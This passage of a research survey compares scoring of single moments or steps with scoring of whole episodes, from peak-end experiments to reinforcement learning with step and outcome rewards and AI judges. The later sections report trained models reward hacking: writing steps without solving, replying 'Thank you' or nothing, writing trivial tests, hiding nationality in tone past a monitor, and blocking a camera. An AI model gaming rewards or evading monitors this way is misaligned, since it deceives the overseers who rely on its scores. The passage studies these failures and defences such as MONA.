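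According to a third position, *securitism*, what an agent should do depends on what they can bring about by deciding now. Suppose Procrastinate would accept without intending to write, and would fail to write only for that reason. A sincere decision to accept and write would then produce the comments, so Procrastinate should make it. If no decision made now would lead to the comments, Procrastinate should decline. This suggests that someone scoring steps should treat later behavior as fixed only if the present choice cannot change it.

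### Two right answers that cause a crash

Smith's 1978 paper also contains an example in which the steps happen at the same time. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes illegally without speeding up. There are four things she could do, from best to worst:

1. Stay in her lane and not accelerate.
2. Change lanes and accelerate, which disrupts traffic a little.
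3. Change lanes and not accelerate, which disrupts it more.
4. Stay in her lane and accelerate, which sends her into the back of the truck.

Suppose Jones is driving behind a truck and is going to change lanes without accelerating. Given that she is going to change lanes, it would be better if she accelerated. Given that she is not going to accelerate, it would be better if she stayed in her lane. Each judgment is correct as long as the rest of her behavior stays the same, but if she follows both, she accelerates in her lane and hits the truck.

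Separability fails here because in one lane accelerating is better than not accelerating, and in the other it is worse. Smith concluded that we should evaluate complete combinations of the actions an agent can perform at a given moment. On this view, Jones should choose the first option, even though she is about to choose the third. A judge who scores an agent's steps can avoid the same mistake by treating everything the agent does at one moment as a single step.

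## Experiments on how people judge moments and whole episodes

In studies of real episodes instead of imagined ones, psychologists have people rate each moment as it happens and afterwards rate how good or bad the whole episode was. They then look for a formula that connects the moment ratings to the overall rating. According to the *peak-end rule*, the average of the ratings for the most intense moment and the last moment predicts the overall rating well. *Duration neglect* is the finding that an episode's length has little or no separate effect on the overall rating.

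### Film clips

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students short films without a plot, such as penguins diving off a glacier or the amputation of a limb. Each of the 12 test clips had a short version of about half a minute and a long version roughly three times that length. Every student saw the long version of half the clips and the short version of the rest. While watching, the students moved a slider to show how they felt, and after each clip they rated their overall pleasure or discomfort.

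Peak and end together correlated 0.78 with the overall ratings of pleasant clips (a later summary gives 0.77) and 0.69 with those of aversive clips, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. After the researchers controlled for peak and end, duration correlated only 0.06 and −0.02 with the overall ratings. The students rated long aversive clips worse than short ones, but their discomfort also grew as these clips went on, which was enough to explain the difference.

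The clips were a weak test of whether the peak and the end have special importance, because each clip was much the same from beginning to end. For aversive clips, the peak and end ratings correlated at 0.91, and the peak alone predicted the overall rating better than the two together. The clips gave clearer evidence against the idea that people judge an episode by adding up its moments. Viewers of the long clip of waves on a beach felt positive on average throughout, but they rated it lower overall than viewers of the short version did (45 against 51 out of 100). Only 16 people saw each version, however.

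In a second experiment, 96 students ranked the clips for a videotape meant to minimize overall unpleasantness. The original figures show that duration had a small effect on these rankings, although Kahneman and colleagues later wrote that it had none. On a scale where 8 was the worst rank, long aversive clips averaged 5.1 and short ones 4.6 when students ranked them from memory. The gap was larger, 5.3 against 4.3, when students had known about the ranking task in advance.

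### Colonoscopies

In 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman published a study of patients in Toronto who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. Kahneman and colleagues report that the patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. The average of the peak and end discomfort ratings correlated at 0.67 with the later rating. Duration correlated with it at 0.03, although procedures ranged from a few minutes to more than an hour.

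One objection is that sedatives can distort the sense of time, and only 17% of these patients had no drugs. Kahneman replied in Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000), *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, in which researchers who disagreed set out their positions. He pointed out that the patients had a prompt every minute, and that the physicians, who had taken no drugs, also neglected duration when they judged the patients' pain.

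In a randomized trial with 682 patients, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested how the end of the procedure affects ratings of the whole. For half of the patients, the physician left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but usually milder than what came before. These patients rated their pain in the final minutes lower than the other group did (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10), and they rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9).

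The trial is good evidence that a milder ending improves the memory of a procedure, but it gives less support to the peak-end formula. Average pain correlated more strongly with the overall rating (0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) did. The effect on behavior was uncertain. Over about five years, 53% of the patients with the milder ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, but this difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical histories and findings.

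### Thirty more seconds in cold water

The best-known experiment, reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), put 32 male students through two painful trials. In the short trial, they held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which still hurt. Half of them did the long trial first. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

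Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial. The preference was strongest among the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen during the last 30 seconds. Their ratings dropped from 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale up to 14, and 17 of them chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who had felt little or no relief, 5 chose it. In a second experiment, without ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 people chose the long one.

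Most students chose the trial they remembered as less uncomfortable. Many knew it had lasted longer but did not use that knowledge. One student compared the durations afterwards and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

### The condition that these choices break

The choices violate *temporal monotonicity*, the condition that adding discomfort to the end of an episode can only make it worse. Any rule that adds up moments satisfies this condition, including the rule in Kahneman and colleagues' theorem.

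The choices do fit the dominance axiom from the theorems on sets, under which adding an item better than all the others improves the set. The last 30 seconds added to the total pain but lowered the average, because they were milder than most of what came before. The students judged each trial as if its quality were the average of its moments.

Carol Varey and Kahneman had found the same pattern in 1992, when people judged someone else's discomfort from a list of ratings made every five minutes. They considered the series 2-5-8 worse than 2-5-8-4, although the second contains the first and five more minutes of discomfort. Several rules give this result:

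| Rule (higher means worse) | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 | Worse episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 | 2-5-8-4 |
| Mean | 5 | 4.75 | 2-5-8 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 | 2-5-8 |
| Sum plus the last change | 18 | 15 | 2-5-8 |

The last rule, from *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2000), counts every minute of discomfort but gives extra weight to whether things were getting better or worse at the end. Somebody who followed it would violate temporal monotonicity without neglecting duration. So the cold-water choices alone cannot show that people neglect duration, as Kahneman accepted in the joint article.

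People rarely make this mistake when they see both series together. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, nearly everyone who chose between two profiles like these picked the one with less discomfort, while most people who judged profiles one at a time followed the peak-end rule. People who see both series can easily notice that they start with the same three numbers and that one then adds a 4. Someone who sees only one series has to form an overall impression of it, and a typical moment is a convenient substitute for that impression. The cold-water students had experienced both trials, but they compared their overall impressions of the trials, not the two profiles.

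### Sequences that improve

People also care about the order of moments. Suppose a patient needs four dental treatments in a week, with pain levels in the order 2, 3, 4, 5 or 5, 4, 3, 2. The total pain is the same, but Ariely and Loewenstein report that most people prefer the decreasing order. Discounting predicts the opposite, since it gives later pain less weight. Ariely and Loewenstein list similar results for payments, vacations, gambling and academic performance.

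Giving later moments extra weight could explain this preference, as it could for Velleman's two lives. Another finding that Ariely and Loewenstein cite is harder to reconcile with adding up the values of moments. George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in 1993 that people also care how evenly the good and bad parts of a sequence are spread. Someone who wants to spread two restaurant dinners over a month may prefer to eat out this weekend if they stayed home last weekend, but not if they went out. This preference violates separability because the better choice for one weekend depends on what happens on the others.

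The weight people give to an ending can also depend on whether they think the whole episode is over. In a 1991 study that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, students talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Their feelings during the last session closely matched their evaluation of the whole relationship if they believed it was now over, but not if they expected to meet again. If the effect arose only because recent moments are easier to remember, both groups should have shown it.

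### Replications and failures

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results in a meta-analysis. Peak and end correlated 0.58 on average with overall evaluations, while duration had an effect close to zero. But the simple average of all moments predicted the evaluations about as well as peak and end. The evidence that people's overall ratings behave more like averages than totals is therefore stronger than the evidence that people use only the peak and end.

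To separate the two explanations, researchers have to check whether the peak and the end help predict the overall judgment beyond what the average predicts. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) did this in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, with 1,889 people in Germany and Poland. At four or five random times a day for four weeks, participants reported how happy they were. They then gave an overall judgment. The researchers tested three wordings of the final question and defined the peak and the end as single moments, days or weeks. Ten of the 18 effects they tested were statistically significant.

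All these effects were small. The average alone explained between 34% and 55% of the variation in the final judgments, depending on the question, and adding peak and end never raised this by more than three percentage points. The happiest and last single moments both influenced answers to "In general, I feel happy", but neither had a significant effect when the question asked people to estimate their average response. Scharbert and colleagues also list earlier studies of daily life that found only one of the two effects, or neither after controlling for the average, though some of these studies had fewer than 80 participants.

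Duration neglect has exceptions too. In several experiments that Ariely and Loewenstein review, people gave weight to duration when the pain varied over time, or when they also had to estimate how long an unpleasant sound had lasted. Li and Lapate (2022) showed students sequences that mixed pleasant and unpleasant clips, and found a peak-end effect without duration neglect.

### Mistakes of memory or better judgments?

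Kahneman and colleagues, who ran the cold-water experiment, call the choice of the long trial a mistake. Their participants mentioned no advantage that could justify the extra pain, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water. The participants also tended to wrongly remember the long trial as less cold at its coldest. On this view, ratings of single moments are the better evidence, and a developer could use them to correct overall judgments.

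It is sometimes reasonable for a rating to ignore duration. In Ariely and Loewenstein's example, a colleague asks about your trip to the Grand Canyon because they want to know whether it is worth a visit. You would mislead them if you answered "wonderful" because you had spent two weeks of slightly better than average days there. They can decide separately how long to stay. Kahneman replies in the joint article that people remember the duration-free impression and then rely on it in choices where duration matters. Ariely and Loewenstein think this rarely causes harm, because people usually know or control how long their next experience will last.

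Overall judgments may also include something that moment ratings leave out. All three researchers agree that the most important feature of an episode can be what gave it meaning, as in "that was the colonoscopy when they discovered the polyp", which a minute-by-minute record of pain doesn't contain. Fredrickson (2002) suggested, as a hypothesis for future work, that the moments that reveal most about a person's life dominate overall evaluations.

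Comparing episodes side by side can help distinguish mistakes from considered judgments. The preference for a longer painful episode usually disappears when people see both profiles, so it is probably a mistake by their own standards. The preference for improvement persists when people compare the two sequences of dental treatments directly, and also for many readers who compare Velleman's two lives, so it is hard to explain as a failure of memory. In both cases, though, people may not be imagining the moments as equal.

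Recent critics doubt that moment ratings can serve as the standard. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, argues that they can do so only if they capture everything relevant about each moment and if the episode would contribute the same amount to any life. Colonoscopies may fail the first test because a patient may feel fear, hope or curiosity that a pain scale misses. They may also fail the second, since Read still doubles up in fear when recalling a painful colonoscopy from years before. Read could not think of any episode that clearly passes the second test, and concludes that we may be able to apply the standard only to whole lives.

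Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, objects to separability with the example of a beer and a football game. Playing first and drinking afterwards gives ratings of 6 and 7, while drinking first gives 5 for the beer and −3 for the game. The earlier reply about the afternoon walk covers this case, and the summed ratings, 13 and 2, rank the two orders correctly. Mitrouchev's more serious argument is that what people remember may matter more to them than what they felt at the time. Kahneman himself moved toward this view. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said he had gradually become convinced that people want to be satisfied with the story of their lives, rather than happy from moment to moment.

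### From painful minutes to long plans

Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that their episodes were short, that the participants were passive, and that no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. The effect of endings seems to occur in active episodes too. Shadmehr (2013) describes an experiment in which people produced a force themselves and preferred a longer effort that ended gradually to a shorter one that ended abruptly. But nothing suggests that an early action in that task changed which actions were possible later, as logging in to a website does.

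The end of an agent's run also differs from the end of a painful episode, because the run's last state often contains the result. Holding a hand in cold water produces nothing except the experience, so giving the last moments extra weight is hard to justify. If an agent makes several clumsy attempts and then repairs the program, a judge may be right to give most weight to the end. Likewise, the people in Knox and colleagues' delivery game had good reason to consider where a segment left the vehicle. A developer therefore can't use the experiments on pain and film clips to decide how much the end of a run should count.

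The experiments are more informative about how to ask for judgments. Varey and Kahneman's participants, who read a list of ratings and evaluated the whole, were much like someone reviewing the log of an agent's run. A reviewer who rates runs one at a time may overlook 20 wasted steps if the run finishes smoothly, but notice them when a shorter run with the same result is next to it. This is a prediction, since the experiments measured judgments of pleasure and pain rather than of work. Kahneman and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to ask people separately how long the episode lasted and how good or bad it was on average, then combine the answers. A developer could similarly have the reviewer judge the typical quality of the steps and count the steps automatically, but would still have to decide how much each additional step should count against the run.

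## Training experiments with step rewards and outcome rewards

In reinforcement learning, ratings change how the agent later behaves, whereas rating a film clip or a medical procedure doesn't change it. An agent can therefore learn to get good ratings without doing the task well, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Step rewards give an agent more to learn from than a single reward for the result, but also more scores to exploit. Training experiments show which effect is stronger in particular cases.

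### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used grade-school mathematics problems to compare rewarding each reasoning step with rewarding only the final answer. Both methods led to similar numbers of wrong final answers. But among problems with a correct final answer, the best model trained purely on final answers made a reasoning mistake in 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with step rewards. These figures are rough, and the first ranges from 2.1% if both human raters had to find a mistake to 22.8% if only one did.

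Step rewards may not explain the gap either, because the second model had first learned to imitate human-written solutions and the first had not. Another model made reasoning mistakes in 3.4% of cases. It also started from human-written solutions, but then trained on solutions chosen by a reward model that had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that this reward model's predictions agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from.

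The training on step rewards treated each step as a separate task and never added up the steps' scores. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step and continued from the one that a reward model scored highest. It later learned to imitate the chosen steps.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for single steps on harder problems and tested whether a reward model trained on them could pick a correct solution out of many. With 1,860 solutions per problem, it succeeded 78.2% of the time when it ranked solutions by the product of their step scores, and 77.6% when it used the minimum. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it succeeded 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. But Lightman and colleagues did not use the scores to train the model that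 wrote the solutions, so that model could not learn to exploit them.

Early in the labeling, when solutions grew step by step from candidates the labelers had accepted, some got stuck in endless sequences of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress.

Since then, developers have found ways to label steps automatically and have extended step rewards to agents, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) recounts. They have also trained models directly on the scores, but *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that models trained this way can exploit systematic flaws in a reward model without reasoning any better. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model, listed step reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) set out to explain such failures in *Stop Summation*.

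### Plans without solutions

Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model on Lightman's step labels and used its scores to train language models on mathematics problems. In standard reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, which are usually discounted. Training makes steps with high credit more likely and steps with low credit less likely.

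The table shows one of their training examples, without discounting. The first three steps discuss how to approach the problem, and the other six try to solve it but contain mistakes. The last column shows the credit under the rule the researchers proposed instead.

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
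| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Under the sum, all three thinking steps get positive credit and all six solving steps get negative credit, including the two that the reward model rated well. The model being trained therefore learned to write more thinking steps and fewer solving steps. Eventually it wrote lists of sensible steps, such as "rewrite each term using these identities", without doing the calculation.

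The scores reward this. The reward model reads from left to right, so it gives the first three steps the same scores whatever follows. If the response had stopped after those steps, its total would have been 2.71, more than the 2.54 it got with an attempted solution. Each additional thinking step with a score near 1 would have raised the total further.

### The minimum instead of the sum

Cheng and colleagues noticed that developers who use step scores to choose among finished solutions often rank the solutions by their worst step. They proposed using the same rule in training. If step w has the lowest score of the n steps, the credit for step t is

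G(t) = min(r(t), …, r(n)) if t ≤ w, and G(t) = 0 if t > w.

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get nothing because they no longer affect the minimum score.

The researchers did not have to rewrite the training algorithm. They multiplied each score by a weight before the usual summation:

r*(i) = r(i) · exp(−r(i)/T) / [exp(−r(1)/T) + … + exp(−r(n)/T)]

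The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. As T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step, so the sum of the weighted scores approaches the lowest score. Training used T = 0.1, and with this value the first five steps in the example get about −0.66 each, the next two −0.58 and the last two −0.01.

This rule keeps credit within the range of the step scores, however long the response is, and an extra thinking step can never raise the minimum. Under the sum, an extra step can add almost a full point, so the range of credit grows with the number of steps.

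The main experiments used about 8,000 mathematics problems and three models from the open Qwen family. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of competition-level problems. Models in the last column received step scores on every problem and outcome rewards on a tenth of them.

| Model | Before training | Step scores (minimum) | Outcome rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
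| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as outcome rewards and reached the same accuracy with around 30% as many training steps. With summed step scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 updates, and adding outcome rewards did not prevent it. By update 80, average accuracy had dropped to around 30%, below that of the untrained model.

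The advantage of combining both rewards is less certain than it appears in the table. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of it comes from one competition, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% with both rewards and 60% with either one alone. Average accuracy on the other four test sets was between 45.3% and 46% in all three cases. However, the combination also did best on the other two models, where its lead does not depend on AMC23. All these figures come from the best version of each model saved during training, so they don't show what happened to some models later.

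### Answers of one step, or none

Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, every run eventually failed. In the run they describe in most detail, the share of correct answers fell sharply after about 270 updates while the step scores kept rising. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The reward model gave such openings high scores because it had no information about whether a solution would follow.

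The example above shows this weakness. If the response had stopped after its third step, its minimum would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70. Using the minimum removes the reward for adding more thinking steps, but it still gives a higher score to a fragment with no mistakes than to a real attempt that contains one. Outcome rewards on 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to keep training stable, because a fragment never contains the right answer.

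Another failure came from the baseline, the average score of other responses to the same problem, which the algorithm subtracts to see whether a response did better than usual. When the researchers subtracted an average at every step, responses with more steps lost more. The model then put its whole solution into one step by leaving out the blank lines that separated steps. The researchers solved this by applying the baseline to tokens instead of steps.

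Outcome rewards had a weakness too. In a run that combined them with doubled step rewards, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the automatic checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating repetitive responses as wrong helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

### The sum or the scores?

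Cheng and colleagues identify the sum as the main cause of reward hacking. Their comparison supports this for the scores they used, since the same reward model led to an early collapse with the sum and useful training with the other rule. But those scores measured whether each step was correct, and a response can make ten correct remarks about how to start without solving the problem. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had already argued that the product or the minimum suits scores of this kind.

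A sum of progress scores would not have had the same flaw, because idle steps score 0. If a model that starts with a 40% chance of solving a problem stops without an answer, its total is −0.4, whether it made many remarks first or none. This works because progress scores include the final result, so developers can't use them to train without outcome information.

Subtracting 1 from each correctness score would only replace one failure with another. The three thinking steps would score −0.03, −0.25 and −0.01, so the model would no longer gain by adding them. But every other step would also have a negative score, so an empty response would score highest. The product of correctness probabilities has the same problem, because each additional step can only lower it. All these rules combine judgments of the steps a response contains, and none of those judgments reflects that the answer is missing.

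Scoring a run by its lowest step score also assumes a setting like mathematics, where one error can invalidate everything that follows. If a data-analysis agent guesses a column name wrong and then corrects it, the minimum would give the run the score of the bad guess and no credit for the recovery.

### Video editing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found reward hacking in a system that did not add up step scores. They trained an agent, based on the model Qwen3.5-9B, to edit movie trailers. It had four types of task: selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions. The last type, called Fine Cut, was the longest, and the untrained agent's attempts at it averaged 87 turns.

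An outcome reward between 0 and 1 measured the quality of the finished edit. For the step rewards, an AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn +1, 0 or −1, and the researchers averaged three such verdicts. The credit for a turn was

credit = outcome credit + λ · step credit.

Every turn of a run received the same outcome credit, which measured how the run's result compared with those of other runs on the same task. The step credit compared a turn's score with the scores other runs got at the same turn number, so a good turn did not raise the step credit of earlier turns. One version of the training kept λ at 0.5 throughout. Another kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates, lowered it to zero over the next ten, and left it there for the last 20.

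| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| With fixed step rewards | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| With fading step rewards | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With fixed step rewards, the agent did better than with outcome rewards on Fine Cut and worse on the other three types. Its shot selection score fell from 0.657 before training to 0.482, about what it would have scored by submitting every available shot. The results were poor mainly because nearly half of the runs hit a limit, such as the maximum of 100 turns, often before the agent had submitted anything.

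The step rewards kept rising after update 30 while the outcome rewards fell. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent overused habits that had helped it at first. It looked at more images, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often, until it ran out of turns.

The judge's instructions make this plausible. A turn earned +1 if it produced new, relevant information, and a routine turn earned 0. Looking at another frame could therefore earn a point, and the scores didn't account for the turn it used up. The instructions penalized repetition only in narrow circumstances, such as when the agent ran exactly the same command three times and got the same output. An agent could avoid the penalty by looking at slightly different frames each time. Before training, the agent took 15 turns on average to put a set of shots in order. It took 32 when trained with outcome rewards and 85 when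 trained with fixed step rewards.

The agent made the same kind of mistake as the self-torturer. Each further look at the footage may have been worth a turn when judged alone, and hardly any single look caused the agent to miss the deadline. The outcome reward reflected the missed deadline but spread the penalty equally over all the turns, while the step rewards kept favoring turns that gathered more information.

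Outcome rewards have the opposite weakness on long tasks, because they give equal credit to good and bad turns in the same run. The judge rated 17% of the untrained agent's turns on Fine Cut as good and 36% as bad, so typical runs contained many of both. On the other types, good turns greatly outnumbered bad ones. This may be why step rewards helped most on Fine Cut, although the researchers did not test this explanation separately.

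Fading step rewards kept most of the benefit. The agent still inspected far more footage than the one trained on outcomes alone, but it usually finished. On the three shorter types, the two agents averaged about the same (0.568 and 0.559). However, Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the step rewards after seeing the version with fixed step rewards fail, and they trained each version only once. Their 81 test tasks came from six films. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, and another task might need a different schedule.

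Detailed guidance can also fail when it isn't given as a reward. In another run, the agent learned to imitate a copy of itself that had received a suggested next action at every turn, and its overall score fell to 0.044.

### Medical questions

Step rewards did better in *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two small models to answer medical questions by searching for evidence and then reasoning about it. The outcome reward depended on whether the answer was right. For the step rewards, an AI judge checked each step against yes-or-no criteria that the researchers had developed with clinicians, such as whether the model had retrieved relevant evidence and whether it had applied that evidence to the patient.

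With outcome rewards alone, the smaller model averaged 41.0% correct across seven tests, and the larger one averaged 56.5%. Adding step rewards raised these averages to 47.8% and 61.2%. The smaller model improved on all seven tests and the larger one on six, but more than half of the larger model's average gain came from one test of medical calculations.

Another version gave each run one combined score for its reasoning instead of a separate score for each step. Accuracy was then 41.5% and 56.8%, almost the same as without any reward for reasoning. The benefit thus came from telling the models which steps were good. The gains from step rewards shrank to 1.1 and 2.1 percentage points when the models had first learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

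Several differences could explain why these models did not end up like the video editor. Their step rewards had a tenth of the weight (λ = 0.05). The algorithm compared each step with others taken in a similar situation and with similar evidence, rather than with steps at the same turn number in other runs. The runs were also much shorter, so the models had less opportunity to put off the answer. No experiment has varied these features one at a time.

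Other studies from 2026 also disagree. Of those cited by Zhao and colleagues, Dong and colleagues report gains from correcting the credit for tool calls inside failed runs, while Pu and colleagues argue that outcome rewards are enough for long tasks if the agent explores widely.

### Rewarding approval and nothing later

In the experiments described so far, the outcome reward has mostly been the trustworthy one. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied tasks where the outcome reward can't be trusted. They distinguish *single-step* reward hacking, in which one undesired action gets a high reward, from *multi-step* reward hacking, in which getting the high reward takes at least two steps. Multi-step hacking can be hard to detect because each step may look harmless.

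Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such combinations, since it credits each step with the rewards that come later. The researchers' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes this link. The agent learns to maximize only

r(now) = immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. This is the same as setting the discount factor to zero. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see why they would. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, under MONA, an agent choosing a step has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make the step look better to the overseer than it is.

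The MONA experiments used three environments, two of which involved the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward if the tests were valid and correct, and another for the share of tests that the code passed, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second reward easy to earn. MONA used the same rewards but did not let the second one influence the test writing. The model then earned less reward in training but wrote better code, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests.

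In the second environment, the model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, with a monitor penalizing any mention of it, and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then rejected the English applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, many of the decisions no longer matched the correct ones. With MONA, such changes made no difference, and the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

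The monitor's penalty may not be what led the model to hide the nationality. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still encoded the nationality in its tone instead of stating it. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the run when a box fell in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, collecting the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. The researchers also tested settings between the two methods by varying how many steps ahead the agent could plan. When the overseer's approval was inaccurate, the agent needed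 to look further ahead to complete the task, but if it looked too far ahead, it blocked the camera again. Even with quite inaccurate approval, some intermediate settings worked well.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA works only if approval does not depend on what happens after the step. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model decide on each rewritten application, then checked the result to calculate the approval. The model again learned to encode nationality in its tone, because the fixed copy responded to that tone.

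Developers often estimate forward-looking step scores in much the same way. Because these scores agree with the ranking of whole runs, they reproduce any fault in the outcome reward. If writing easy tests raises the chance of passing, an accurate progress score will reward the model for doing so. MONA avoids this by allowing a step judgment to contradict the measured outcome.

An overseer who predicts a step's usefulness must still assume something about the steps that follow, as in the case of Professor Procrastinate. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest to ask whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task personally, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. They expect it will often be better to ask how useful the step is if the agent continues, without letting the overseer see what the agent then does.

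With MONA, however, the agent can't discover good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. That would have weakened AlphaGo's play with no offsetting benefit, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the outcome reward is unreliable, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people can't always tell which. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer check. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

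MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Smaller steps leave less room for such hacks but make the agent depend more on the overseer's foresight. The researchers advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately.

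## Tests of AI judges that score steps and whole runs

In several of the training experiments, an AI judge, usually a language model with written instructions, scored the steps. Researchers can also test such judges on finished runs without training anything on the scores. These tests measure how accurately a judge scores steps and whole runs when no agent has learned to exploit it. Some also help explain why a judge's step scores and whole-run scores disagree.

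### A judge that reads only the reply

The simplest judge of a whole run reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) examines what such a judge misses, using 400 runs at a simulated customer-support desk where the agent can take actions such as looking up orders, checking whether a refund is allowed and issuing it. A fixed script produced 100 correct runs. A program produced the other 300, 50 for each of six types of fault, by changing one thing in a correct run and replaying it.

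Four of the six types leave the reply unchanged. For example, the agent may refund the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible. In 125 of these 200 runs, the customer still got the right result despite the wrong step.

Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, saw only the request and the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs in each of the four types. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because their requests and replies were the same. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the rate at which a judge flags the correct originals, which gives zero for these four types.

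When the same model was given every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these runs and none of the 100 correct ones. But it rarely checked the reply. It flagged only 9 of the 50 runs with an invented promise added to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". In one case it checked all six steps, found that they followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%.

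The last type of fault was stopping too early. The judge flagged 48 of these 50 runs, but in 34 of them it blamed a step that the run did not contain. Blaming an absent step is reasonable when the fault is a missing action, but a judge that may only score existing steps cannot do so. Cheng and colleagues' models exploited this gap by earning high step scores for fragments without a solution.

Early stops were harder to catch when a model drove the agent. Of 60 such runs, 13 failed the automatic checks, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked each step flagged only 6 of the 13, because the replies in the other 7 read as if the agent had resolved the case. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed.

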